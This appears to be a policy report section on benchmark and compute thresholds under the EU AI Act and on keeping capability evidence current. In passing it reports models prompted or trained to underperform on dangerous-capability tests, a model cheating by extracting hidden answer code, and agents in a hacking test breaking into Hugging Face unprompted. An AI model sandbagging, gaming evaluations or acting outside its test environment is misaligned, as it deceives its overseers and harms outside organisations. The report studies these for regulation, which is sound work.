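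The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 keeps the 10^25 threshold, and no delegated act adding a benchmark is known. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) reported that a review of the compute threshold was a priority for the year but work on the criteria for systemic risk was not, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If that is still the plan, a new compute figure will probably come before a benchmark threshold.

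A minister's briefing could summarise the position like this:

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can add benchmarks to this test but is not known to have done so. Companies may cite benchmark scores to argue that a model does not belong in the category.

### Compute or benchmarks as the trigger

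The best argument for compute is that providers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to reserve the computers. They can then notify the regulator while there is still time to secure the model and plan its tests. Providers can't benchmark a model until it exists, and forecasts of scores can be well off. Compute is also a single number that never saturates, needs no prompt and is harder than a benchmark score to lower on purpose without making the model worse. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but also uses it to decide which models are general-purpose, with a threshold of 10^23 operations plus the ability to generate language, images or video. It considers it unfeasible to list every task such a model must perform.

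California and New York also use compute, not benchmark scores, to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms those duties, although their models could be just as dangerous.

Moving the EU's threshold up to the American figure would provide only temporary relief. The *International AI Safety Report* expects the training compute of the largest models to grow about fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes

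log(10) ÷ log(5) ≈ 1.43 years

or about 17 months. By then the largest models would be as far above the new line as they had been above the old one.

Supporters of benchmarks can reply that the Act is meant to cover capable models, while compute measures the resources used to make them. Better data and algorithms let later models match earlier ones with less compute, so a fixed threshold eventually misses efficient models and catches ordinary ones. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25. They can hardly all be among "the most advanced", as the Act's definition requires. Training compute also doesn't reflect how much a model improves when a user gives it more compute to answer.

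Benchmarks measure what the Act is meant to regulate better than training compute does, but they are a worse basis for imposing duties automatically. A provider needs to know its obligations before training, when there is no score yet, and it has a reason to choose test settings that lower the score. It works better to use compute first and benchmarks second. The regulator can use compute to determine which companies must notify it and submit to testing, then run its own benchmarks and exempt models that are clearly behind the frontier. For capable models below the compute threshold, the Commission can use its power of designation, with benchmarks as part of the evidence.

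The Act already allows most of this, but there is no official procedure that fixes the tests, the settings, the reference model and the margin of error. Without one, a provider and the Commission could run the same benchmark on the same model and reach different but reasonable conclusions.

### The eight reporting items

The table compares what the Commission's guidelines request when a provider cites benchmark scores with what Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

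| Item | Commission guidelines, 2025 | Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and date | One legal "model" covers all the provider's later versions | Models named, many with a release date, in a table from February 2025 |
| Who ran the test | The provider may supply its own results or forecasts | Provider or regulator, with the regulator's better result taking precedence |
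| Tasks, runs and margin | None requested for benchmarks, although compute needs two significant figures | One or three runs per question-and-answer test, no margin |
| Elicitation | Expected tool use and context length, but no prompt or number of attempts | Prompt style, temperature and basic tools for agents, but not the state of safeguards |
| Human baseline | None, because the Act compares models with each other | None, for the same reason |
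| Known faults | Not requested | Saturation, wrong labels, contamination and some broken results |
| Real-world claim | The model is not among the most advanced | The model has high-impact capabilities, which is not a finding about systemic risk |
| Evidence cutoff | The time of notification, with a duty to report substantial changes | A review every six months |

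## Judging whether a benchmark is fit for regulatory use

A regulator that wants an official testing procedure under the AI Act first has to decide which benchmarks are good enough to affect a company's legal duties. Researchers made most benchmarks to compare models or methods, and one that does this well can still be a poor basis for a legal decision.

### What regulation demands of a test

A researcher can live with a rough test because a later study can correct the mistake. A company that takes on legal duties because of a wrong score has spent the money by then, and it may sue. Regulatory use therefore makes five demands that researchers can often ignore:

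- The test has to measure a concept in the law, such as "high-impact capabilities", and not just an ability that was convenient to test.
- A second run on the same model should lead to the same decision.
- A company shouldn't be able to change the decision by training on the questions or by having the model answer badly on purpose.
- The company must be able to find out how its model got the score, and challenge it.
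- The regulator has to be able to explain why the cut-off is, say, 80% and not 75%.

Some regulators avoid a fixed cut-off. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes guidance under which the US Food and Drug Administration judges evidence from AI by its context of use instead of a set performance threshold. The agency doesn't have to defend an arbitrary number, but a company can't tell in advance whether its evidence will be enough.

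The demands can also conflict. A company needs to see the questions to challenge them, but once it has seen them it can train on them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) proposes keeping the live questions private and making the procedures public. A regulator could also publish questions after retiring them and let an independent expert inspect disputed ones in confidence. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that regulators should provide venues where diverse stakeholders, not only the regulated company, can contest an evaluation.

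### Weak definitions and missing statistics

Published benchmarks often lack what a regulator would need to defend a score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what their makers claimed. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

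The sample came from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model discarded the papers that looked irrelevant, and 29 specialists read the remaining 522 and kept 445. Usually only one specialist coded each paper. On 46 papers that two people coded, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time, so "about one in six" is safer than "16.0%". The share of contested definitions is probably even less reliable, because it takes more judgement to code. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

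Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, took a different approach at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). They started from well-cited critical papers and followed the references and citations to others, without a keyword search. This gave them about 100 papers from 2014 to 2024, or about 110 in the version published in October 2025. They sorted the criticisms into nine kinds:

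- poor data and documentation
- weak construct validity
- neglect of social context
- narrow scope
- commercial motives
- gaming
- reliance on a test's popularity
- saturation
- dangers that nobody foresaw

One of their examples is a model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when X-rays showing drains were excluded. A regulator who saw only the original score could have approved the model without knowing that it relied on signs of existing treatment.

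Eriksson and colleagues looked for papers whose main purpose was to criticise benchmarks, so their review can show what goes wrong but not how often. Bean and colleagues provide better evidence of how often problems occur, since they included benchmarks whether or not anyone had criticised them.

The Joint Research Centre's *AI benchmarking* (2025), a summary of the review, lists conditions for relying on a benchmark, including good documentation, clearly defined tasks and metrics, coverage of real-world abilities, analysis of errors, and regular updates that guard against gaming and contamination. These conditions are sensible, but they don't specify how well a benchmark must meet them, so two officials could apply them to the same test and disagree. Eriksson and colleagues themselves say that regulators need a standard method for judging benchmarks more than they need standard benchmarks.

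### Whether the tests cover the risks in the law

A well-made benchmark can still miss the danger a law is meant to address. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research, three abilities central to loss of control.

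That finding covers questions from only six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues began with tests that five large developers report publicly, then left out coding and mathematics tests as having little direct relevance to safety. They also left out a test from SecureBio, the maker of the Virology Capabilities Test, although it was on their list. The remaining six mostly test general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. The finding therefore supports only the claim that a company can't show it has assessed loss of control by reporting scores on these six. Relevant tests do exist elsewhere, such as the AI Security Institute's RepliBench, which covers self-replication.

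The percentages in the study need more caution than the zero:

- Two benchmarks supply 89% of the questions. One of them, MMLU, has about 16,000 questions of its own, so the study's count of 115,700 apparently includes the training questions distributed with it.
- The reported 88.2% coverage of "harmful manipulation" consists mainly of questions about false statements and social bias. Only 642 questions test manipulation, persuasion or deception.
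- A count of questions gives a multiple-choice item the same weight as a long agent task. Adding all 20 RepliBench tests would increase the total by 0.01%.

A language model sorted the questions, and it agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 (0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies). But it labelled only 31 of the 194,955 questions as testing offensive hacking. At that rate, a sample of 597 would contain an average of 0.1 such questions, so the check provides almost no evidence of how well the model identifies rare subjects. The count of zero for self-replication is still believable, because a common-sense quiz would not be expected to test it.

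A year later, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, assembled 19 public benchmarks covering all four of the Code's systemic risks, including loss of control. But their loss-of-control category includes deception, power-seeking and general misalignment, so scores in it don't mean that anyone has tested the three missing abilities. They warn that experts may reasonably disagree about which benchmark belongs to which risk.

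Governments that want to use AI agents themselves also lack suitable benchmarks, according to *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026). Its criteria, derived from seven theories mostly about public administration and automation, are that a benchmark should follow a whole process, use realistic tasks, include work that public bodies do, and report both cost and fairness. The researchers searched 1,312 papers and found no benchmark that met all the criteria. Only 1.9% reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost.

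A language model coded these papers too, and the researchers checked it against 54 that they had labelled by hand. It agreed poorly with them on whether a benchmark follows a whole process (0.29, where 1 is perfect), and it judged that benchmarks did so much more often than they did. This leniency makes the finding of zero more convincing. But the model was stricter than the researchers about which tasks belong to the public sector (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The criteria are also meant for buying or deploying an agent. A regulator deciding whether a model can help build a weapon has little need to know its cost per task or its fairness between groups.

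### How companies can game a test

Under the AI Act, a company may want its model to score low on an ability test, but it will want the model to score high on a safety test, where a high score means the model refuses harmful requests.

Scores can be too high because a model saw the questions during training. Eriksson and colleagues describe a check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming puzzles added to the website Codeforces before 5 September 2021, but none of those added later. Developers rarely provide the information needed to rule out this problem. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues cite, only 9 of 30 models came with a report on how far their training data overlapped with the test.

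A developer could also make a model score low on purpose. In another 2024 experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They could also train models to hit a chosen score. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has done this to avoid regulation.

Emmerson and colleagues try to counter memorisation by rewriting each question in several ways and placing it in a simulated work setting. They exclude the score on the original wording from the final grade. Under their "worst-case" rule, which counts only a model's lowest score on each question, the 18 models' safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points.

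Part of that fall is automatic, because the lowest of several results can't be higher than their average. Suppose a model responds safely 80% of the time, and each question has five versions with independent results. The chance that it responds safely to all five is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

so its score would drop from 80% to 33% even if none of the versions was harder than the others. A regulator may still prefer the worst-case rule, since an attacker can try many wordings, but the fall isn't a measure of how much memorisation had inflated the original score.

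A company can also dispute whether a rewritten question still tests the original harm. A human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of the rewritten items did. And rewriting does not stop a model from failing on purpose.

### How far the sceptical conclusion holds

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are currently "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of providing the assurance policymakers want. The evidence supports this. If a test can miss whole categories of risk, and a company can lower its score at will, a good result can't establish that a model is safe.

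The four reviews don't show that regulators would do better without benchmarks, because none of them compares decisions made with benchmark scores to decisions made without them, or to decisions based on training compute alone. The reviews are also not fully independent of each other, since four of the five people who wrote the public-sector review also worked on the one by Bean and colleagues.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, makes a stronger argument against tests of agents. Such a test may depend on generated tasks, a simulated user and an automatic grader, and a fault in any of them affects the final score. If the stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, what remains is at most

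0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

or 42%. Caban calls this a heuristic, and nobody has measured those percentages for a whole test. The underlying problem is real, though. In one benchmark he cites, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. He also says that he isn't arguing that tests of agents are worthless.

Errors multiply when one stage feeds into the next, but separate tests can correct each other. Suppose three tests each give the wrong answer about a model 20% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A majority of them will be wrong with probability

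3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10%. If all three have the same fault, such as leaked questions or a model that recognises tests and underperforms, the error stays at 20%. A regulator should therefore combine tests that differ in format and origin. Prandi and colleagues likewise recommend a "portfolio of evidence" that includes attacks by experts and monitoring of the model in use.

Imperfect tests are most defensible as a way to decide which models to examine closely. In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 have a dangerous ability. A test flags 9 of those 10, but also 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If a flag automatically triggered legal duties, two-thirds of the 27 flagged models would be subject to them by mistake. If it triggered only a closer examination, the regulator would examine 27 models instead of 100 and miss one dangerous model. Whether missing that model is acceptable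 depends on how much harm it could do, which the test doesn't measure.

The claim that benchmarks work better than compute alone for regulatory decisions is reasonable but unproven, because nobody has published how often either method leads to wrong decisions. The table shows what the evidence supports for different uses.

| Use of the score | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Choosing models for closer testing | Reasonable, if the regulator allows for false alarms and misses |
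| Showing that a model has an ability | Good evidence if the tasks are close to that ability and the questions have not leaked |
| Imposing duties automatically | Weak, because nobody knows how often the decisions would be wrong |
| Releasing a company from duties | Weak without other evidence, because a company can lower the score |
| Certifying that a model is safe | Not supported |

### A procedure for regulators

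A regulator could take a benchmark through seven steps:

1. Write down the legal concept and the decision that the score will affect.
2. List the abilities that the concept covers, match the tasks to them, and record which abilities have no task.
3. Have specialists check the answers and the grading, and compare scores on the published questions with scores on new, unpublished ones.
4. Estimate the error from the choice of questions, the variation between runs and any disagreement between graders.
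5. Set the cut-off according to the cost of each kind of mistake, before seeing which companies it would affect.
6. Plan for gaming by running the test independently with some secret questions, and give companies a way to challenge the result.
7. Set a review date, and name the events that would bring it forward.

Caban proposes a minimum grader agreement of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, when a score affects compliance. The language models that grade answers for Emmerson and colleagues reached 0.78 to 0.82 on a similar measure, so they would be borderline.

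### Running GPQA Diamond through the procedure

GPQA Diamond is a realistic candidate because the JRC's outside experts included it in their proposed scoring method. Suppose the European Commission wants to use it to find models that fall below the AI Act's compute threshold but may still match the most advanced ones. The score would affect only whether a model gets a closer examination. The Commission would also have to name a reference model, as in the experts' method.

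The 198 science questions don't test coding, the use of tools, long tasks or languages other than English, so the mapping leaves most of a general-purpose model's abilities untested. But Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that GPQA scores correlate highly with general ability, which makes the test a plausible screen alongside a test of agents. The Commission still couldn't use it to assess any of the four systemic risks.

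Specialists could recheck all 198 questions in a few weeks to find wrong answers in the key. Leakage is a bigger concern because the questions have been public since 2023. The Commission could pay for 200 new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. If a model got 85% on the old set and 75% on the new one, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so the drop would probably not be due to chance. But the new questions might be harder, which the Commission could check by giving both sets to a new group of scientists. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on newly written questions similar to those in the school mathematics test GSM8K, probably because of contamination.

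To estimate the error, the Commission should compare the two models question by question, since both answer the same ones. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the reference model gets right, *c* the number that only the other model gets right, and *n* the total. The margin on the difference between their scores is approximately

1.96 × √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) ÷ *n*

Suppose the reference model gets 190 right (96%) and the other gets 184 (93%), with *b* = 9 and *c* = 3. The difference of 3.0 points is smaller than the margin of 3.4. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a margin of 4.5. The second model is not clearly behind, so the Commission should examine it.

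It would be safer for the Commission to examine every model within 10 points of the reference than only those that aren't clearly behind it. The narrower cut-off would be far too easy to game. If the second model gave wrong answers to three more questions that the reference model got right, it would be 4.5 points behind with a margin of 3.8, and its developer would escape examination. To get more than 10 points behind, the developer would have to give up 14 correct answers, and the gap between that score and the advertised one would be much harder to explain. The drawback of the wider cut-off is that more ordinary models would be examined unnecessarily.

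The Commission should run the test itself, keep the new questions secret, and investigate any model that scores well below its developer's published figure. A developer that disputed the result could see its model's answers and the settings, and ask an independent specialist to review particular questions. Each question on a test of this size is worth half a point, so a single faulty question would rarely change a decision based on a 10-point cut-off.

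Leading models already score around 96%, so the review should come within six months, and sooner if the secret questions leak or a second reference model reaches the top. Saturation matters less here than in a ranking, because a test that can't distinguish between the two best models can still identify one that is 20 points behind. But as ordinary models improve, more of them will come within 10 points, until the screen no longer excludes any.

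The Commission could publish the outcome like this:

> We use GPQA Diamond and a test of AI agents to choose which general-purpose models to examine more closely. We examine any model that scores within 10 percentage points of the reference model on either test. A GPQA Diamond score alone does not place a model under the rules for systemic risk, exempt it from them or show that it is safe.

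## Keeping capability evidence current

A score can be accurate and well documented on the day of the test and still mislead someone who reads it a year later. The evidence in a document is at least as old as the document's evidence cutoff. To judge how much a score's age matters, a reader also needs to know when the test took place and how fast the measured ability has been growing.

### Four delays between a test and a decision

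The first delay is between testing a model and publishing the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the testing group posts its results, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. These should take a day, but the software often breaks and reviewers have to check for cheating, so the process takes at least one to two weeks. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and METR posted its time horizon on 8 May.

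More time then passes between a result's publication and the cutoff of the report that uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives time horizons of just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These match METR's results for GPT-5, as quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. METR posted those results in early August 2025, almost four months before the report's cutoff at the end of November.

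Review and production fill the time from cutoff to release, which was about two months for the safety report.

There is no limit on how long after its release evidence can be used. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, which covers the report's presentation at a Kenyan university, gives a count of 700 million weekly AI users in the present tense, although the count dates from before December 2025. Websites can also make old evidence look new. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources labels its copy of a November 2025 update to the safety report "Date updated: 1 June 2026".

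### How far a number moves during a delay

If a quantity doubles every *T* months, then over a delay of *d* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*d*/*T*)

Over 12 months, a time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, if it doubles every seven months, and by 2^(12/4), or 8, if it doubles every four months. A half-hour horizon would grow to about 1 hour 40 minutes at the slower rate and to four hours at the faster one. The factors for successive delays multiply. If a report takes six months to write and is read six months after it is finished, a horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 2.8 during each delay, and by 8 in total.

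The formula works for quantities that grow by a steady factor, such as time horizons or training compute, but not for percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%.

The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time, *T*, which can itself go out of date. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies time horizons by 3.6 and the second by about 17. A writer should therefore give a range and say which period each doubling time covers.

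Progress may have sped up again since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, a one-year-old description of Anthropic's models is now as outdated as a two-year-old one would have been before. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

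### First case: the half-hour time horizon

The safety report's time horizon figure of just over two hours was already out of date when the report was released. METR had posted a longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. On 29 January 2026, five days before the release, METR put that model's time horizon at 320 minutes and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. The report's figure for "the most capable systems" was therefore less than half the highest published estimate.

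The 80% figure, rounded to "about half an hour" in the report's opening pages, also became outdated quickly. On METR's chart, the best 80% value was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and just over 3 hours on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Mythos Preview. Someone using the formula should count the delay from the test rather than the cutoff, which makes it nine months. Starting from 25 minutes, the formula predicts about one hour with a seven-month doubling time and two hours with a four-month one, compared with the just over three hours METR measured.

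Part of that rise comes from a change in the test. In January METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. It also increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's 50% time horizon rose by 55% as a result, although the model hadn't changed. At a seven-month doubling time, 55% equals more than four months of progress.

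If GPT-5's 80% figure had risen by the same proportion, it would be about 39 minutes. The increase to just over three hours would then be 4.8-fold instead of 7.4-fold, almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicts for nine months. This correction is only rough, because METR also fixed a modelling mistake in March. It had measured human working times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

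Bengio and colleagues projected that systems could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if time horizons kept doubling every seven months. At that rate, a horizon of 30 minutes at the end of 2025 reaches three hours in about July 2027. METR recorded a three-hour horizon 14 months earlier. The projection was conditional on a trend that then got steeper, so it wasn't a mistake. But ministers who received it in a briefing in the summer of 2026 would have been expecting an advance that had already happened on METR's tasks.

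Later results are harder to add to the same line. METR warns on its page that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) reported that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

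A larger time horizon also doesn't mean that AI has become more useful at work by the same factor. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks. He writes that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The formula can update a benchmark figure, but a claim about jobs or productivity needs new evidence of its own.

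### Second case: a benchmark that lost its value

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real programs, became a poor measure of the best models because the test had faults and its answers had leaked. No growth formula would have predicted this. Documents continued to cite the benchmark after the faults were public.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the audit |
|---|---|---|
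| 3 February | The safety report charts scores up to November 2025 | 20 days before |
| 23 February | OpenAI publishes an audit and stops reporting scores | 0 |
| 13 April | The AI Index puts the rise in scores among its main takeaways | 49 |
| 4 June | A House witness uses the test to argue that AI progress is on trend | 101 |
| 3 September | Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" | 192 |

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit by OpenAI, which had helped create the 500-task benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each candidate problem. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks. Some automated tests required details that the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so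 a correct repair could fail. Others checked for features that nobody had requested.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found faults in 82 of them (59.4%). It chose tasks that a strong model often failed, which are more likely to be faulty, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362, and it is well above the 5–10% in the analyses that Epoch AI had cited.

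It also casts doubt on the highest scores. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. Anthropic reported 93% for Mythos Preview, or about 465 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 47 that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. Perhaps the reviewers were too harsh, or the model guessed what the tests required. The answers may also have been in its training data. The witness's comparison of 93% with a forecast of 87% depends on which explanation is right, and that can't be determined from the score alone.

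OpenAI found evidence of leaked answers. It used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the material, but it doesn't measure how many points that added to their scores.

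OpenAI had an interest in the result because it competes with the companies whose scores it questioned. But it published examples that others can check, and its own model was one of the three that had memorised answers. Epoch AI's later rating also supports the audit.

The safety report's writers couldn't have known about an audit published 20 days later, and most of their chart is still useful. Faulty tasks can't easily explain the large rises in early scores, and OpenAI itself says the benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first. The AI Index appeared seven weeks after the audit. That may have been too late to change a 400-page publication, but there was still time to add a note to its website. The witness had more than three months to find the audit, and searching for the benchmark's name would probably have been enough.

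The replacement for a discredited benchmark may also be flawed. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of leaked answers. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken. An official who had promptly updated a document to cite SWE-bench Pro would have had to correct it again.

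### Third case: a statement that something has not happened

The safety report's section on cyberattacks states that nobody had reported a fully autonomous end-to-end attack by AI in the real world. A single event can make such a statement outdated, even if the underlying ability grows slowly.

That event came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model and were taking part in an internal hacking test called ExploitGym. Without being instructed to, they acted on the open internet and broke in using stolen or compromised credentials. The newspaper says they were looking for answers to the test. METR's investigation in August concluded that their main aim seemed to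 be finding out how the test's scorer worked.

The breach does not make the report's sentence false, because the sentence covers what people had reported before December 2025. But a minister can no longer accurately repeat it in the present tense by saying that AI agents have never attacked a real organisation without a person directing them.

The breach doesn't refute other claims. It doesn't show that criminals have handed whole attacks over to AI, because the agents began in a developer's own test, where their task was to hack something and the developer had deliberately limited the guardrails. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version of a model. A success rate also can't be calculated from one incident.

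Whether the breach contradicts the report's statement that current systems lack the capabilities for "loss of control" depends on how the term is defined. Bengio and colleagues use it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People did stop the agents, so the breach does not meet that definition. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, defines the term more broadly in its September report on the breach, as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The panel points out that eventually stopping one attack does not establish that people can do so reliably. A briefing that cites both documents should print both definitions, or readers may think the scientists changed their minds.

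An updated sentence could read:

The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence published before December 2025, found no report of a fully autonomous end-to-end cyberattack by AI. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. That incident does not show that criminals can run whole attacks with publicly available AI.

### Notes and interim updates

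The easiest remedy is to add a note after the main text is finished. Work on the text of the safety report's first edition ended on 5 December 2024, and the report came out in January 2025. In between, OpenAI announced strong early results for its o3 model, so Bengio added a chair's note about them. Such a note takes a page, and the writers don't have to reopen chapters that reviewers have approved. But anyone who quotes a chapter may never see the note. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no such note, though one sentence on METR's results from December and January would have corrected the two-hour figure.

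The International AI Safety Report supplements its annual edition with interim updates. In an article published by Transformer, Bengio and his two lead writers said that AI was moving too fast for a single annual report. The *First key update* (2025) came out on 15 October and covered capabilities and their implications for risk. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, with technical feedback from the same kind of government-nominated panel as the full report.

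No further Key Update is known, so the series does not cover the three-hour time horizon, the SWE-bench audit or the July breach. The UN panel has partly filled the gap. It issued its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), less than two weeks before the breach. It issued its report on the breach in September. An international panel can evidently issue a short document about one event in about two months, much faster than a yearly synthesis.

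### Live dashboards

A dashboard nearly removes the delays after publication, but it can't include results from tests that nobody has run. METR says its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, and an August 2026 copy listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without time horizons. The highest point on the chart is therefore the best of the models METR has measured, and an unmeasured model may be better.

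Dashboards also change after documents cite them. Someone who cited METR's page for GPT-5 in January and checked the link in February would have found a different number. METR handles this well by keeping a dated log of additions and corrections and a separate view of the old estimates. A policy document that cites a dashboard should give the date of access and the version of the task suite.

### Expiry dates and powers to amend

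An expiry date tells readers when to check a figure again. To set one, a writer first decides how large an error the document can tolerate. If the figure may be out by a factor of *k*, its shelf life from the day of the test is

*T* × log₂(*k*)

For a factor of two, the shelf life is simply the doubling time. The safety report's 25-minute figure was already six months old at release. With a seven-month doubling time it had one month left, and with a four-month one it had expired two months earlier. This doesn't mean the writers should have left it out, but it needed its own date beside it. An entry in a briefing could look like this:

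Claude Mythos Preview has a time horizon of just over 3 hours at 80% success on software tasks, according to a result METR posted on 8 May 2026 using task suite 1.1. An earlier edition gave 25 minutes, based on a smaller suite. The current figure needs checking against METR's page before any use after 8 September 2026.

An expiry date alone would not have been enough for SWE-bench, because the audit came without warning. The document should also list events that would invalidate a figure early, such as the test's maker withdrawing the test or an independent tester finding serious faults in it.

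A threshold in law can't simply expire, since companies need to know their duties. Legislators can instead let a regulator amend it, as the AI Act does with the European Commission. This keeps the law current only if the regulator uses that power. Companies also need notice of changes, so a legal threshold will always lag further behind the evidence than a briefing needs to.

### How much review to give up for speed

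The fastest outside evidence often comes with conditions. METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day the model came out. METR had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. Companies could comment on the safety report, but their comments could be rejected. An official who wants evidence on launch day may have to accept a developer's involvement, and should mention it beside the result.

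Quick publication also produces mistakes, as METR's March correction shows. But review takes time and still misses errors, such as the safety report's faulty 77% claim about software vulnerabilities, which got through several rounds. Review is most valuable for judgements, such as what a hacking score means for a hospital, whereas one careful person can check that a number matches its source in an hour.

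Some evidence goes out of date because people change how they work. The study that found AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% used tools from early 2025. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says newer data suggest that recent models speed developers up. It also says its original method has become unreliable, because some developers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to accelerate. The true benefit was probably larger than the raw data suggested, but METR couldn't say by how much. For a briefing written in mid-2026, the newer result is a better guide to whether AI helps than the more precise but outdated 19% figure, provided the briefing explains why it has no reliable percentage.

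Governments can put a document's explanations and judgements through full review once a year and keep the figures on a separate dated page, which a named official checks every three or four months. Each change should appear in a public log with the old value and the reason. If a new figure would alter a judgement in the reviewed text, such as whether a threat is serious enough to justify a new law, the reviewers should assess it before a minister relies on it.
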